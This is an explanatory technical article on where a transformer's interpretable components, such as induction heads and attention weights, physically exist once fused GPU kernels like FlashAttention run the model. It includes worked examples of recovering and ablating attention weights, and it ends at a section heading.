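# Where a transformer's components are when compilers, fused kernels and multiple GPUs run the model

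## Components, kernels and claims about location

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, passes these lists through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained transformer computes that output from its input. Researchers describe the model as a set of components: attention heads, MLP layers and their neurons, and the residual stream that connects them. Many of their findings are location claims, which are claims that the model carries out some computation in a named component.

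A transformer is also a program, and it mostly runs on graphics processors (GPUs). Engineers heavily rewrite that program to make it faster. Compilers merge neighbouring operations, hand-written GPU code leaves out intermediate results, and a large model's weights may be spread across eight GPUs. Researchers still describe the model in the same way, although the GPUs are doing rather different things. How much of a claim about a component's location still holds depends on what was originally claimed.

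### The induction head

An attention head is, roughly, a part of a layer that copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) analyzed small transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, and in the two-layer models they found a kind of head they named the induction head. If token A was followed by token B earlier in a text and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability the model assigns to B as the next token.

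This takes two heads. A head in the first layer writes information about the previous token into each token's vector. The induction head, in the second layer, compares the current token, A, with that information at every earlier position, puts most of its weight on positions that follow an A, and copies the token there, which is B. A one-layer model cannot do this, because a head computes each weight from the vectors at only two positions, and without an earlier head neither vector contains information about the token before it.

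Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, turned the idea into a test for transformers of any size. They gave each model a random sequence of tokens repeated several times. A head counted as an induction head if it attended to the tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current one (prefix matching) and raised the probability of those tokens (copying). They then ablated heads one at a time, replacing each head's contribution with zeros, and measured how much the model still gained from a longer context by comparing its prediction error on the 500th token with its error on the 50th. In small models without MLPs, almost all of the gain appeared to come from induction heads. For small models with MLPs, they considered the evidence that induction heads were the main mechanism only suggestive. They had no ablations for their full-scale models, which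 had up to 13 billion parameters, and relied mainly on correlations.

Later experiments on larger models fill part of that gap. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) studied Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads. They ranked the heads by prefix matching and set the attention weights of the top ones to zero while the model classified short strings as patterned, such as XHXH, or unpatterned, with ten worked examples in the prompt. Removing one head had little effect, but removing three or more cut the model's recall on patterned strings by 75% to 77%. Removing more heads also led to broken output, so some of the damage may be general and have little to do with induction.

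A control with random heads helps to tell these apart. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) tested the closely related Llama-3-8B and found that removing the top 1% or 3% of heads, ranked by prefix matching, did much more harm than removing as many heads at random. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) zeroed every induction head. Models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on a synthetic prediction task, whereas zeroing an equal number of other heads did little or no harm. A 3-billion-parameter model did badly but stayed above chance, which suggests that it had another way to find the answer.

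These results show that the heads matter for the behaviour, but they show less about what the heads compute. In a comment printed with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested this more closely in two-layer models by replacing a head's attention scores with idealised ones written by hand. For the previous-token head, the idealised scores recovered 99% of the loss that removing the head would have caused. For the induction head, a simple rule recovered about 65%, and a rule that also matched two tokens in a row added another 10%, which left about a quarter of the head's contribution unexplained.

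The claim "induction happens in this head" is thus fairly definite. The head has an address in the model's description, made up of a layer and a head number. Overwriting the value at that address ruins the behaviour, overwriting values at other addresses mostly does not, and the numbers that researchers read there roughly fit the algorithm. The claim can be true even if the head does other things and depends on other heads. Olsson and colleagues found a head in layer 7 of a 40-layer model that passes the induction test and also matches words across English, French and German. An induction head depends on the previous-token head, and when Elhage and colleagues corrected a diagram after finding a bug in their software, they found that two of their induction heads also drew on a head that spreads its weight over the last several tokens. The claim is about the model's description rather than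 a place on a chip. The experiments needed a variable in the model's code that held the right numbers, and it made no difference where the hardware stored them.

### One layer of Llama-3.1-8B

The running example is Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta. It has 32 layers of identical shape. Doan and colleagues count 1,024 heads and 458,752 neurons in all, or 32 heads and 14,336 neurons per layer. Each token's vector has 4,096 numbers, and each head works with vectors of 128 numbers.

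Write $x_i$ for the vector of token $i$ on entering the layer, and $\hat{x}_i$ for the same vector after a rescaling step called normalisation. Head $h$ computes a query for the current token, and keys and values for all tokens up to and including it:

$$q_i^h = W_Q^h \hat{x}_i, \qquad k_j^h = W_K^h \hat{x}_j, \qquad v_j^h = W_V^h \hat{x}_j$$

The attention weights come from comparing the query with each key. Softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

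$$A_{ij}^h = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i^h \cdot k_j^h}{\sqrt{128}}\right), \qquad j \le i$$

(Llama also rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position before it compares them.) The head then averages the values by these weights, multiplies the average by its output matrix, and the layer adds the results of all heads to $x_i$:

$$x'_i = x_i + \sum_h W_O^h \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h\, v_j^h$$

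The MLP layer comes next and works on each token separately. Neuron $m$ has two vectors, $g_m$ and $u_m$, with which it reads, and one, $d_m$, with which it writes:

$$a_{i,m} = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_m \cdot \hat{x}'_i)\,(u_m \cdot \hat{x}'_i), \qquad x''_i = x'_i + \sum_m a_{i,m}\, d_m$$

SiLU is a smooth function that lets positive numbers through and keeps negative ones near zero, and $a_{i,m}$ is the neuron's activation. Neurons in older transformers have a single reading vector but otherwise work the same way. The residual stream is the running value $x_i, x'_i, x''_i$ and so on through the layers. Elhage and colleagues call it a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and only holds the sum of everything written to it so far.

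Llama's attention heads are not fully separate, because its 32 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values. $W_K^h$ and $W_V^h$ are the same within each group of four heads, so a researcher who overwrites one value vector changes all four. Pan and Li (2025) explain in *A Survey of LLM Inference Systems* that heads share keys and values to save memory. Until it finishes a request, the program keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache, and having fewer sets makes the cache smaller.

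| Value in one layer | Numbers per token |
|---|---|
| Residual stream | 4,096 |
| Queries | 32 × 128 = 4,096 |
| Keys | 8 × 128 = 1,024 |
| Values | 8 × 128 = 1,024 |
| Attention weights | 32 × the number of tokens so far |
| Weighted averages of values, before the output matrix | 32 × 128 = 4,096 |
| Head outputs, if kept apart after the output matrix | 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 |
| Neuron activations | 14,336 |

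### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation removes a component's contribution and measures what changes. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes two common methods, which replace a head's output with either zeros or its average over a dataset. Using the average is less likely to give later layers values that never occur in normal use.

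Ablations also differ in how far their effects can spread. Olsson and colleagues distinguish a full ablation, in which removing the head can affect everything downstream, from a pattern-preserving one. For the pattern-preserving ablation, they first ran the model unchanged and saved every head's attention pattern. They then ran it again with the chosen head's output set to zero and the saved patterns forced in, so the ablation could change what later heads copied but not where they copied it from. Their main tables of results use this version, which requires a program that lets the experimenter read the attention weights and put saved ones back in.

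Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define activation patching as overwriting activations during one run with activations saved from a run on another input. It is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation. *PatchLens* (2026) gives a simple example with three runs. In the first, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and in the second, it completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but the researcher overwrites the activation at one layer and one token position with the corresponding activation from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts.

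*PatchLens* also too readily treats an unchanged output as a sign that the information was somewhere else. Kadem and Zheng point out that two heads may do the same job, in which case removing either has little effect while removing both has a large one. Positive results need care as well. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) showed, in experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, that the choice of metric and of the altered input can lead to different conclusions about which components matter. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) includes a checklist for reviewers to confirm that the target and granularity of a patch match the causal claim. For example, patching a whole layer's output cannot support a claim about one of its heads.

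A researcher can zero-ablate a head before the run by setting its output matrix to zero in the stored weights. Any program that loads those weights will then run without the head. Patching, by contrast, requires access to the value during the run. This is easy in the reference implementation, the unfused model code that runs one operation at a time, because the value is in an ordinary array and the researcher can attach a hook, a piece of code that reads or changes the value as it passes.

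### What the GPU does

A data-centre GPU has a hundred or more small processors and a large memory that they share. A program on the host computer controls the GPU by launching kernels. A kernel is a GPU program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, or several merged ones. A kernel usually divides its output into rectangular blocks called tiles, and the processors compute different tiles at the same time, in no guaranteed order.

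A kernel's tile size depends on what runs fastest on the particular GPU, and the choice need not take the boundaries between heads into account. When Llama-3.1-8B computes queries for a batch of tokens, the result has a row for each token and 4,096 columns, with the 32 heads side by side. A tile 128 columns wide can hold exactly one head's queries for some of the tokens, and a tile 256 columns wide can hold two heads' queries.

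GPU memory comes in levels. Main memory (HBM, for high-bandwidth memory) holds tens of gigabytes or more, and every kernel can read and write it. On-chip memory, meaning the registers and shared memory inside each processor, is much faster but holds only some hundreds of kilobytes per processor, and its contents do not ordinarily carry over from one kernel to the next. Moving data between the two levels often takes longer than the arithmetic. A current data-centre GPU can do some hundreds of operations of 16-bit matrix arithmetic in the time it needs to fetch one byte from main memory. For each token, the step that adds the attention output to the residual stream performs 4,096 additions, reads two vectors of 4,096 two-byte numbers and writes one. That is about 24 kilobytes of traffic, or six bytes per addition, so the arithmetic units are idle for most of the step. Large matrix multiplications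 keep these units busier when many tokens share the weights that a kernel has loaded, but when the model writes a single reply token by token, they too spend most of their time reading weights.

Fusion merges several operations into one kernel so that the values between them need not go through main memory. In the MLP layer, for example, two matrix multiplications give 14,336 gate values $g_m \cdot \hat{x}'_i$ and as many up values $u_m \cdot \hat{x}'_i$ for each token. Unfused code then launches one kernel that reads the gate values and writes their SiLU, and another that reads this result and the up values and writes their product. Together they make five passes over 14,336 numbers, counting each read or write of an array as one pass. A fused kernel reads the gate and up values, applies SiLU, multiplies, and writes the product, which takes three passes and reduces the memory traffic by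 two-fifths.

Materialising a value means writing it in full to main GPU memory, where other programs can read it. The fused kernel materialises the neuron activations but not the output of SiLU. Each of the 14,336 numbers in that output is held briefly in a register, which the processor then reuses, so a researcher has no array to read.

Even materialised values tend to be short-lived. PyTorch, the software library in which most researchers run these models, frees an array's memory once the array is no longer in use and reuses the addresses for later arrays. The residual stream in the reference implementation is therefore a succession of arrays, each with 4,096 numbers per token, stored at whatever addresses were free, rather than one lasting object. The KV cache lasts longer because the model uses it to process later tokens.

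### A description chosen in advance

Elhage and colleagues describe attention heads as independent units, each adding its own output to the residual stream. This description is already a rewriting of ordinary code, which multiplies all the heads' results by one large matrix and never forms the 131,072 separate numbers in the table above. Those numbers are therefore absent even before the program is optimised. Elhage and colleagues present their framework as a way to reframe transformers in "equivalent, but non-standard ways", and they think the form of a computation that people understand best will probably differ from the form that runs most efficiently.

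In *Transformers for software engineers*, on the blog Made of Bugs, Nelson Elhage wrote the model out as a short program. One version of his attention head, written for insight, works directly on residual stream vectors and never computes a query, key or value. It combines the query and key matrices into one function and the value and output matrices into another. The result is the same as with the usual method, which is more efficient and does compute queries and keys. By his formulas, the usual method takes $2 d_{\text{head}} n (2 d_{\text{model}} + n)$ multiplications per head for $n$ tokens, and the alternative takes $2 d_{\text{head}} n (2 d_{\text{model}} n)$. With the dimensions of GPT-3, a width of 12,288 and 2,048 tokens, the alternative needs about 1,900 times as many multiplications.

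Elhage and colleagues also intervened on a value that the program never formed, though this took extra runs. They wanted to know how much their two-layer model relied on information that one head copies and another copies onward. This contribution is a term in the expanded equations, and no array holds it. They ran the model several times with its attention patterns frozen, and in each run replaced the heads' outputs with those saved from the run before, starting from zeros. Each further run let through paths that were one head longer, so the differences in loss between runs gave the contribution of each path length. The two-head paths mattered little in that model.

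None of this makes the components arbitrary. Removing the three or more heads that score highest on prefix matching, out of 1,024, severely damages a model's ability to recognise patterns, which should not happen if heads were only a way of describing the model. But equivalence here means that two programs give the same outputs for the same inputs, and such programs can still differ in which intermediate values they compute, where they store them and for how long. Whether a machine state counts as a component depends partly on the philosophical question of what it means to implement a computation. Much of the matter can be settled by examining actual programs and checking what physical state, if any, corresponds to each component. That state may be an array in main memory, a tile that passes through a few registers, or partial sums on several GPUs, or there may be none until the program recomputes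 the component.

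## FlashAttention and the attention weights that are never stored

The prefix-matching test for induction heads uses a head's attention weights, which the reference implementation stores in an array. Programs that serve models to many users at once usually don't create such an array. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) report in *ORIGAMI* that vLLM and SGLang, two open-source serving programs, compute attention by default with kernels from the FlashAttention family. These kernels give the same output as ordinary attention, apart from rounding, but never write the attention weights to main GPU memory.

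### What standard attention stores

Take one head and a text of $N$ tokens, and stack the queries, keys and values into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ with $N$ rows and 128 columns each. The head then computes

$$S = \frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{128}}, \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}(S), \qquad O = AV$$

where $S$ holds the scores, $A$ the attention weights and $O$ the weighted averages of the values. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, describe the standard implementation as three steps. The program reads $Q$ and $K$ and writes $S$, then reads $S$ and writes $A$, then reads $A$ and $V$ and writes $O$. It therefore materialises two matrices with $N$ rows and $N$ columns.

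At 8,192 tokens, each of these two matrices has about 67 million entries, which take up 134 MB at two bytes per entry. $Q$, $K$, $V$ and $O$ take up about 2 MB each. A layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads, so its attention weights take up 4.3 GB and its scores another 4.3 GB. Tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so nearly half the weights are zero, but a simple implementation stores the whole matrix. Later layers can reuse the space, but every layer has to move the data. For each head, the program moves 537 MB of scores and weights in or out of main memory, compared with 8 MB for $Q$, $K$, $V$ and $O$ together.

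The weights are also too big to keep on the chip. An A100 GPU has 108 processors with 192 KB of fast memory each, or about 21 MB in total, which is too little for even one head's weights. An earlier fused kernel in NVIDIA's FasterTransformer avoided much of the traffic, but *FlashInfer* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the kernel's use of on-chip memory grew with the length of the text, so it did not work for long texts. The difficulty is the softmax, because each weight depends on all the scores in its row.

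### The FlashAttention loop

FlashAttention merges the three steps into one kernel. It cuts the keys and values into blocks that fit into on-chip memory and works through them one block at a time. The kernel handles many queries together, but the calculation for each query is separate. For a query $q$, it keeps a running maximum $m$, which starts at minus infinity, a running sum $\ell$, which starts at zero, and an accumulator $o$ of 128 numbers, which also start at zero. Blum and colleagues print the loop line by line. In slightly simpler notation, the kernel does the following for each block of keys:

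1. It computes the scores, $s_j = q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{128}$.
2. It updates the maximum, $m' = \max(m, \max_j s_j)$.
3. It computes a rescaling factor, $\alpha = e^{m - m'}$, which is 1 if the maximum has stayed the same.
4. It exponentiates the scores relative to the new maximum, $p_j = e^{s_j - m'}$.
5. It updates the running sum, $\ell \leftarrow \alpha \ell + \sum_j p_j$.
6. It updates the accumulator, $o \leftarrow \alpha o + \sum_j p_j v_j$, and sets $m$ to $m'$.

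After the last block, the kernel divides $o$ by $\ell$ once and writes the result as the head's output for that token. It can also write the log-sum $L = m + \ln \ell$, a single number.

The maximum is there to prevent overflow. A score of 100 would give $e^{100}$, which is more than a 32-bit floating-point number can hold, whereas an exponential taken relative to the maximum is never above 1. The price is that earlier blocks used an older and perhaps smaller maximum, and the rescaling factor corrects for this. After any number of blocks, with the sums running over the keys so far,

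$$\ell = \sum_j e^{s_j - m}, \qquad o = \sum_j e^{s_j - m}\, v_j$$

The factor $e^{-m}$ cancels in $o/\ell$, so the result is exactly the average that softmax gives.

The kernel still computes every score, so it reduces memory traffic but not arithmetic. Dao and colleagues timed attention in GPT-2 medium on an A100 at 1,024 tokens, including the backward pass, which computes gradients for training. FlashAttention did 13% more arithmetic than the standard implementation but cut main-memory traffic from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB and the time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

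The original 2022 version of FlashAttention loaded a block of keys, went through all the queries, and wrote each query's unfinished output back to main memory, already divided by the sum so far. Newer kernels instead load a block of queries and go through the keys, so the accumulator can stay on the chip until it is complete.

### Four keys in two blocks

Suppose a query has four keys, with scores $0$, $\ln 2$, $\ln 4$ and $0$, and the values are the single numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4. The exponentials of the scores are 1, 2, 4 and 1, which sum to 8, so the attention weights are 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.125. The head's output is 0.125 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.125 × 4 = 2.625.

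FlashAttention, with two keys per block, gets there as follows.

| | Block 1 (keys 1 and 2) | Block 2 (keys 3 and 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0, ln 2 | ln 4, 0 |
| Running maximum | ln 2 | ln 4 |
| Rescaling factor | 0 | 0.5 |
| Exponentials | 0.5, 1 | 1, 0.25 |
| Running sum | 1.5 | 0.5 × 1.5 + 1.25 = 2 |
| Accumulator | 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 2.5 | 0.5 × 2.5 + 1 × 3 + 0.25 × 4 = 5.25 |

Dividing 5.25 by 2 gives 2.625, as it should. During the computation, the kernel held 0.5, 1, 1 and 0.25 for the four keys, but none of these is that key's attention weight. They are not proportional to the weights either. The kernel computed the numbers for keys 2 and 3 relative to different maxima, so both are 1 even though key 3 has twice the weight.

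When the maximum rises in the second block, the kernel halves the accumulator, because it has already added the exponentials of keys 1 and 2 into it and doesn't go back to halve them separately. Dividing the exponentials of keys 3 and 4 by 2 would give their correct weights, but the kernel divides only the accumulator. No key's final weight is therefore ever held anywhere, even in a register.

### Recovering a weight afterwards

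The output alone does not determine the weights. In the example, weights of 0, 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125 would also give 2.625. A real head's output has 128 numbers, too few to determine the weights when there are thousands of keys.

With the query, the keys and the log-sum, it is easy. The log-sum equals the logarithm of the softmax denominator, so

$$A_j = e^{s_j - L}$$

In the example, $L = \ln 4 + \ln 2 = \ln 8$, and the weight of key 3 is $e^{\ln 4 - \ln 8} = 0.5$. At four bytes each, the log-sums of one head for 8,192 tokens take 33 KB, compared with 134 MB for the weights.

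FlashAttention itself uses this method in training. The backward pass needs the attention weights. Instead of storing them, the program keeps the output and the softmax statistics and recomputes each tile of weights on the chip. Dao and colleagues found this faster than reading stored weights from main memory, despite the extra arithmetic.

A researcher who wants only some of the weights can use the log-sum to compute each one from a single query and key, rather than from the scores of the entire row. The prefix-matching test, for example, needs only the weights on positions that follow earlier copies of the current token. Checking one such position for every token in a text of 8,192 tokens takes 8,192 dot products per head, whereas the full pattern has 67 million entries.

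Recovering the weights requires the queries and keys. The keys are still in the KV cache, but programs normally discard the queries as soon as the attention kernel has read them, so the researcher must either save them during the run or run the model again. Saving the queries takes 2 MB per head at this length. Kernels also differ in whether they output the log-sum. Ye and colleagues treat the output and log-sum together as the standard result of an attention operation in FlashInfer, a library of attention kernels for serving. The recovered weights come from a second calculation, so they may differ slightly from what the kernel effectively used, and whether the first run implemented them at all is a separate question.

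### Two ways to remove a key

Changing an attention weight during the run is different from reading it afterward. Suppose a researcher removes key 3 from the example to find out what it contributes.

One way is to mask its score by setting it to minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of the score is then zero, so the other keys get all the weight, split 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and the output is 2.25. The other way is to set its attention weight to zero after the softmax and leave the other weights unchanged. The weights then sum to 0.5, and the output is 0.125 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 4 = 1.125.

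Masking gives the output that the head would have produced if it could not attend to the token. Zeroing removes the token's actual contribution, 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, but later layers then receive an output computed with weights that do not sum to one, and softmax never produces such weights.

FlashAttention kernels support masking directly because they already have to mask later tokens. FlashInfer generates its kernels from a template that lets the user insert a mask and a function that changes each score before the softmax. The function receives the indices of the query, the key and the head, so it can change a single score in one head. The template has no corresponding function for attention weights, and such a function would have nothing to act on, because the loop above never produces the weights.

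A researcher can still zero a weight indirectly. After the kernel finishes, the researcher can recover the weight of key 3, multiply it by the value and subtract the product from the output, which gives 2.625 − 1.5 = 1.125. Setting the value of key 3 to zero before the run has the same effect in the example, but in Llama it also affects the other three heads in the group and every later token. The researcher can also rewrite the kernel to add key 3's exponential to the running sum but leave it out of the accumulator. The FlashAttention kernel of Dao and colleagues already supports a similar operation, dropout, which sets randomly chosen attention weights to zero during training.

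The choice matters less for whole heads. Doan and colleagues set all the attention weights of their top induction heads to zero, which makes each head's output zero. FlashAttention writes each head's output, 128 numbers per token, to main memory, where a researcher can overwrite it with zeros before the model applies the output matrix. The ablation is then the same as in the reference implementation. Masking all the scores would not work, because the running sum would be zero and the kernel would divide zero by zero.

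A fused kernel can run the pattern-preserving ablation of Olsson and colleagues, which forces attention patterns from one run into a second, without storing the patterns. A pattern depends only on the queries and keys, so the researcher can save these in the first run and feed them to the kernel in the second, together with the second run's values. The kernel then recomputes the old patterns. At 8,192 tokens, storing a head's pattern would take 134 MB, while its queries and keys take about 4 MB, and even less in Llama, where heads share keys. Forcing the old pattern into only one head is more awkward in Llama, because that head's saved keys also go to the three other heads in its group. The researcher can avoid this by running that head separately.

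### Tiles, splits and packed heads

The equations treat each attention head as a unit, but *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) divides the work on a head among several thread blocks, each a group of threads that runs on a single processor. It does this because a kernel that gave each head one processor would use only 32 of an A100's 108 processors when running one layer of Llama on one text. Within a thread block, it divides the work further among warps, which are groups of 32 threads. The new version was about twice as fast as the first and reached 50% to 73% of an A100's theoretical peak speed, up from 25% to 40%.

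With 128 queries per tile, a text of 8,192 tokens has 64 tiles per head and 2,048 per layer. Different processors may compute tiles of the same head at the same time or at different times. This does not split any token's softmax, because each query belongs to one tile and is compared with all its keys there.

When the model is writing a reply, splitting by query no longer helps, because each request has just one new query per head and possibly a very long list of keys. Kernels can then split the keys. Several processors each run the loop on a part of the list and write a partial output and its log-sum to main memory, and a final step merges them:

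$$O = \frac{e^{L_1} O_1 + e^{L_2} O_2}{e^{L_1} + e^{L_2}}$$

In the four-key example, one processor would take keys 1 and 2 and get an output of 5/3 with a log-sum of $\ln 3$. Another would take keys 3 and 4 and get 16/5 with a log-sum of $\ln 5$. Merging them gives (3 × 5/3 + 5 × 16/5) / 8 = 2.625. The program stores these partial outputs, which the model's usual description does not mention. Each is what the head would output if it could attend only to some of the tokens.

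Other users' requests can affect where the splits fall. FlashInfer sets the maximum length of a part by dividing the total work in the batch by the number of thread blocks, and it leaves short requests whole. The same text may therefore stay whole when the program serves it with longer texts but be split into several parts when it runs alone.

In *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel*, Ringlein, van Lunteren and colleagues (2025) present a similar kernel for vLLM that splits the keys only for small batches of long sequences. They tested it with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on an H100 GPU, using a single request with a 500-token prompt. For a reply of 12,800 tokens, splitting the keys cut the total time by more than half compared with their previous version.

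Kernels can also pack several heads into one tile. Ringlein and colleagues' kernel puts the queries of several successive tokens, for all heads that share keys, into one block. In a Llama model with four heads per group, a block with 16 rows holds the queries of four tokens. A kernel that treated the four heads separately might load their shared keys and values four times. Ringlein and colleagues use 64 rows for long prompts on NVIDIA GPUs and 16 otherwise, so the number of tokens in a block depends on the hardware and the prompt. FlashInfer packs heads in the same way, mainly when there are few queries.

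Packing keeps the heads separate, because each row of the tile belongs to one token and one head and has its own maximum, running sum and accumulator. A head's rows are spread over many tiles, which it may share with other heads, and the kernel uses indices to write the results to the right columns of the output. One can therefore overwrite a head's output or mask its scores, but no processor or period of time is reserved for that head.

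### What FlashAttention-4 changes

FlashAttention-3 adapted the algorithm to NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, and *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, March 2026) redesigned it for the newer Blackwell generation. On a Blackwell B200, one processor can do 8,192 arithmetic operations for matrix multiplication per clock cycle but only 16 exponentials. For a tile of 128 queries and 128 keys, the matrix multiplications and the softmax's exponentials each take 1,024 cycles, so the softmax is now as much of a bottleneck as the multiplications.

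The new kernel therefore computes some of the exponentials in another way. It works with powers of two and splits $2^x$ into $2^n \cdot 2^f$, where $n$ is a whole number and $f$ lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying by $2^n$ only requires a change to the exponent bits of a floating-point number. For $2^f$ the kernel uses a polynomial, and the developers' blog post, also titled *FlashAttention-4*, gives the coefficients:

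$$2^f \approx 1 + 0.6951 f + 0.2276 f^2 + 0.0771 f^3$$

For $f = 0.5$ this gives about 1.41409, and the correct value is 1.41421. The polynomial runs on arithmetic units that would otherwise be partly idle. Using it for every entry would take too many registers, so the kernel uses it for 10% to 25% of the entries in each row and the hardware's exponential for the rest.

Two keys with equal scores in the same row may therefore go through different arithmetic, but the difference is tiny. The polynomial's relative error is at most about 0.009%, about 600 times the hardware's, but the kernel then rounds the results to a 16-bit format, with an error of up to 0.39%. In a test, the two methods agreed to within one unit in the last place of that format for 99% of four million random inputs.

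The other change is to rescale less often. Zadouri and colleagues noticed that the reference maximum need not be up to date, as long as the running sum and the accumulator use the same one. FlashAttention-4 rescales only if the maximum has risen enough for the factor to exceed a threshold, typically 256. In the four-key example, the maximum rises from $\ln 2$ to $\ln 4$, a factor of only 2, so the kernel keeps using $\ln 2$. The exponentials of keys 3 and 4 become 2 and 0.5, and the accumulator and the sum are twice as large as they would be with $\ln 4$.

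| Program | Numbers held for keys 1 to 4 | Accumulator | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 0.125, 0.25, 0.5, 0.125 | none | none | 2.625 |
| FlashAttention, always rescaling | 0.5, 1, 1, 0.25 | 5.25 | 2 | 2.625 |
| FlashAttention-4 | 0.5, 1, 2, 0.5 | 10.5 | 4 | 2.625 |

In this case, FlashAttention-4 holds numbers proportional to the attention weights because it used the same maximum throughout, but that isn't true of every row. Each thread processes one query's row, and if any of the 32 threads in a warp has to rescale, they all do. The numbers the kernel holds for one token can therefore depend on the scores of other tokens in the tile, although its final output does not, apart from rounding. The log-sum is the same in both versions, $\ln 4 + \ln 2$ in one and $\ln 2 + \ln 4$ in the other, so the method for recovering weights still works.

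FlashAttention-4 divides the work on even a single row, which one group of threads used to do. One group now computes the softmax, another rescales the accumulator, and the matrix units do the multiplications. The exponentials overwrite the scores in a special on-chip memory. The developers report that FlashAttention-4 runs up to 1.3 times as fast as cuDNN 9.13, NVIDIA's own library. They also say in the blog post that newer versions of cuDNN include many of the same techniques, so someone who runs a model with NVIDIA's library may get these changes without choosing them.

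### Exporting the large weights with FlashInspect

Some applications need attention weights while the model is serving users. Blum and colleagues surveyed 20 interpretability methods, four of which read attention weights, for purposes such as detecting hallucinations. Their system, OrigaMI, runs such methods inside vLLM. They report that vLLM already writes to memory every other kind of value OrigaMI exposes, and that only the attention weights required a new kernel, which they call FlashInspect.

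FlashInspect runs the usual loop and also lists the keys with large weights. The kernel doesn't have the final sum until the loop ends, so it compares each key's exponential with the running sum. A key's share of the sum can only shrink as the kernel adds more keys, so a key whose share is already below the threshold $\tau$ will stay below it. The kernel saves the scores of the other keys, and once the log-sum is available, a second kernel computes their exact weights and discards any below $\tau$.

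In the four-key example with a threshold of 0.3, the running sum after the first block is 1.5. Keys 1 and 2 have shares of 0.33 and 0.67, so FlashInspect keeps both. After the second block, the sum is 2, and FlashInspect keeps key 3, which has a share of 0.5, but not key 4, which has 0.125. The final weights of the three candidates are 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, so only key 3 remains on the list.

Since the weights in a row sum to one, at most $\lfloor 1/\tau \rfloor$ of them can reach the threshold $\tau$. For a threshold of 0.1, that is ten keys per query, however long the text is. At 8,192 tokens, the final list has at most 81,920 entries per head, compared with 67 million in the full matrix. The list of candidates can be longer, because early keys are compared with few others, so FlashInspect reserves 16 times as much space for it. That space could still run out if the scores kept rising from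 block to block over a long text, in which case the kernel marks the output as incomplete. Blum and colleagues never saw this happen in their experiments.

In tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with inputs of 16,000 tokens and outputs of 2,000, FlashInspect increased the average time per output token by 4.9% and reduced total throughput by 5.2% compared with ordinary vLLM. Recomputing the attention weights separately increased the time per token by 22.7% and reduced throughput by 19.9%. FlashInspect therefore reduced the overhead by a factor of 4.6 for time per token and 3.8 for throughput. Separate recomputation slows serving noticeably but is quite acceptable for research, where the other overheads of attaching hooks are often larger.

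The threshold makes FlashInspect better suited to some heads than others. An induction head that puts most of its weight on one token will show up clearly, but a head that spreads its weight evenly over 20 tokens gives each of them 0.05, so a threshold of 0.1 would leave the list for that row empty. FlashInspect only reads the weights, so it can't patch them. Blum and colleagues think the kernel could instead export the weights at chosen positions without any change to its structure, which would suit the prefix-matching test better.

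## Attention heads when weight matrices are packed, absorbed or rotated

FlashAttention never stores a head's attention weights, but a researcher can recompute them from the head's queries and keys, which the program does compute. However, an engineer can rotate a head's weight matrices, merge them with other heads' matrices or multiply them into neighbouring matrices. The model's output stays the same, but the program may compute different queries, keys and values, or not compute them at all.

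### The QK and OV products

Leaving aside the scaling factor and Llama's position-dependent rotation, a head's score and its contribution to the residual stream are

$$q_i^h \cdot k_j^h = \hat{x}_i^\top \left(W_Q^{h\top} W_K^h\right) \hat{x}_j, \qquad W_O^h \sum_j A_{ij}^h v_j^h = \sum_j A_{ij}^h \left(W_O^h W_V^h\right) \hat{x}_j$$

The QK product, $W_Q^{h\top} W_K^h$, determines how strongly the head attends to each earlier token. The OV product, $W_O^h W_V^h$, determines what the head copies from the tokens it attends to. Elhage and colleagues treat these two matrices as the head's function. To find copying heads, for example, they extended the OV product to run from input tokens to output probabilities and looked at its eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means some combination of tokens raises its own probability. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying.

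Ordinary code doesn't compute either product, because using one directly takes far more arithmetic than using its two factors. In Llama-3.1-8B, each product would have 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or 16.8 million, while each factor has 524,288.

In Llama, each head has a different QK product for each distance between two tokens, because the model rotates queries and keys according to their positions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) writes these products as $W_Q^{h\top}\, \Theta_{j-i}\, W_K^h$, where $\Theta_{j-i}$ is the rotation for that distance. A text of 8,192 tokens involves 8,192 of these matrices per head. The OV product is still one matrix, because the model does not rotate values.

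### A head's output as one term in a sum

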